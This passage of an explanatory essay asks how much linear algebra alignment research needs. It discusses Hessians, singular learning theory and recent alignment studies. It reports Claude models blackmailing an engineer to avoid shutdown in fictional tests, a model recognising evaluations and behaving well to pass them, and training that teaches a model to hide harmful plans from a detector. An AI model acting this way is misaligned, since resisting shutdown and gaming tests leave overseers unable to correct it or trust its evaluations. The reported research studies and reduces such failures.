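The network y = w₂w₁x, trained to output 1 when x = 1, shows what one can learn from this. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, J is the row (1, 1), and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.21, but raising one and lowering the other changes it only to 0.99. An eigenvalue of zero therefore marks a direction in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the outputs. The perfect solutions lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the eigenvector points along this curve at (1, 1) but does not follow its bend. Participants had prepared by discussing posts about "broad basins", regions where the loss stays low while the weights vary widely.

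The participant who described the workshops "wasn't able to get very far" with the exercise, and some others also found it hard. One likely obstacle is size. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, so its Hessian has about 6.3 billion entries. But one can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without ever writing the matrix down,

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(w)}{\varepsilon},$$

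where ε is a small number. This takes two gradient calculations. Repeating the multiplication brings out the top eigenvector. If H has eigenvalues of 20 and 1 along the two coordinate axes, then (1, 1) becomes (20, 1) and then (400, 1), which is already within 0.2 degrees of the top eigenvector. Wentworth's second lecture covers working with large matrices in this indirect way. In a comment on *Content and Takeaways*, Wentworth recommended that lecture and the next for the parts people had found difficult, and added that the participants' confusions had influenced the lectures.

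Another lecture covers how eigenvectors become unstable when eigenvalues are nearly equal. Wentworth raised a similar objection to the word lists from GPT-2. Fluency in linear algebra helps people spot that possible problem from a single plot.

Still, linear algebra was a small part of the workshops. The digit classifier took up three of the 24 sessions, which ran over six weeks. In other sessions, participants looked for holes in alignment proposals, predicted how experiments could mislead, or tried to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings. Wentworth therefore probably didn't believe that linear algebra was the main thing alignment researchers lacked.

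How much linear algebra a newcomer needs is a separate question. Bailey had expected to need a full course before using PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, but found this "very far from true". People at AI labs, among others, had helped cut unnecessary prerequisites from the study plan. Bailey learned the mathematics alongside the programming, reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and built a transformer from scratch. A first course in linear algebra later became useful for understanding transformers. Bailey wanted to become a research engineer, so this experience is better evidence of what people need to start than of what solving alignment would take.

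### Would understanding the matrices be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, agrees that nobody knows what is going on inside the matrices of large networks, but doubts that finding out would be enough to solve alignment. If researchers discovered that a moderately capable model was planning to kill people, they would know not to trust it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable model that made no such plans.

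Yudkowsky also warns against training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, because this partly rewards thoughts that the detector misses. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation vector, and a harmful plan appears as (1, 0). Training that penalises the probe's reading could remove the plan or move it to (0, 1), where the probe reads zero. This argument applies to any detector that covers only part of what a network can represent, whether or not the network is nonlinear.

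Nate Soares has similar doubts. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the prospects for aligning AI smarter than humans are dim without a "science of artificial minds", and that interpretability research could provide a foundation for one. Researchers would meet Soares's high standard of understanding by writing, by hand, small programs that do part of what trained networks do, or by predicting a network's strange failures before anyone observes them.

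Even that might not be enough, because a theory that works in the laboratory has to keep working once an AI has a real opportunity to seize power. Soares compares this problem to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. Linear approximations are especially prone to this problem because they hold only locally. Soares also expects a better understanding of AI systems to make them more capable before it makes them safe.

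One commenter replied that the Wright brothers worked out how to steer only once their gliders flew well enough to learn from. If AI is similar, researchers may need more capable systems to experiment on before they can solve alignment. The comparison is weaker for systems that could do irreversible harm, since a glider crash did not prevent others from trying again.

Others think that alignment needs mathematics, but not mainly linear algebra. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that most current alignment methods work by changing the training data. Two networks can do equally well on that data but compute their answers differently and behave differently in new situations. The researchers conclude that alignment requires understanding how patterns in data produce structures inside a network, and how those structures determine its behaviour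 beyond the training data. They cite the theory of deep linear networks as evidence that networks learn the strongest patterns first, but they look for a more general theory in Bayesian statistics and singular learning theory, which studies models where many different sets of weights give the same behaviour.

This theory can distinguish cases that a Hessian can't. Compare three losses that depend on a single weight and have their minimum at zero.

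| Loss | Hessian at the minimum | Loss is below one millionth for | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | \|w\| < 0.001 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | \|w\| < 0.032 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | \|w\| < 0.1 | 1/6 |

The Hessian is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, even though the basin of w⁶ is about three times as wide. The local learning coefficient λ reflects this difference. A lower value means a broader basin and, in this theory, a simpler solution.

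Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use λ to explain how training could go wrong even with correct data. Let u be a simple shortcut that fits most of the examples, and let v be the intended behaviour, which fits better but is more complex. Bayesian inference gives every possible setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. With n examples, the odds of the region around u against the region around v are approximately

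$$\log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)}\approx(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n-(\ell_u-\ell_v)\,n,$$

where ℓ is the average loss. If the shortcut's loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 5, the shortcut is more probable until there are about 4,200 examples. After that the intended behaviour wins, because n grows faster than log n.

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so the argument is only that the problem could occur, not that it will. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention one experiment in which small transformers trained by gradient descent behaved similarly, approaching a simpler solution before a more complex one. In that case, however, the simpler solution generalised while the more complex one memorised the training data, so a preference for simple solutions can be helpful as well as harmful.

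They also discuss the opposing view that trial and error may be enough, since AI has reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how a network's structure affects generalisation. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at high pressures and temperatures.

### What recent alignment work relied on

Some of the clearest recent progress came from choosing better training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of additional text and tested it on scenarios where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

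| Additional training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice in the last row worked with a small fraction of the data, even though it was much less like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and without this step the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

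None of these methods required anyone to analyse a weight matrix. The training consisted almost entirely of matrix multiplication, but software handles that, and the researchers' contribution was to decide what the model should read. This counts against the idea that a lack of linear algebra holds alignment back, but doesn't refute it, because Kutasov and colleagues have not solved alignment. They can't fully explain why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

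AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. But the failures all had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a change helped. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about failures that appear only when an AI is too powerful for anyone to test safely.

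Benchmarks can also mislead, and linear algebra has already helped researchers detect this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed that awareness. The mathematics used is among the first things taught in a linear algebra course.

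Interpretability research is moving towards uses like this. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write and more urgent to monitor their activations directly. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

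These changes affect which mathematics matters in the near term, though they don't show that the older goal is impossible. A complete account of a network would have to cover everything its activation functions do, while monitoring and steering can succeed with a few useful directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took such directions from the columns of MLP output matrices, one for each neuron. These columns steered models about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not better than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

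Millidge and Black had found that most single neurons in GPT-2 gave word lists without a theme. Shone and Dunlap got better results, perhaps partly because they used different models and also looked at the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Those passages show when the activation function lets a neuron write its vector, which can't be learned from the vector alone.

Another recent method uses a language model to interpret activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method doesn't assume that concepts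 are directions, so it could find things a linear probe would miss. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, and the model that writes the descriptions is powerful and nonlinear, so it could describe things the original model never used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.
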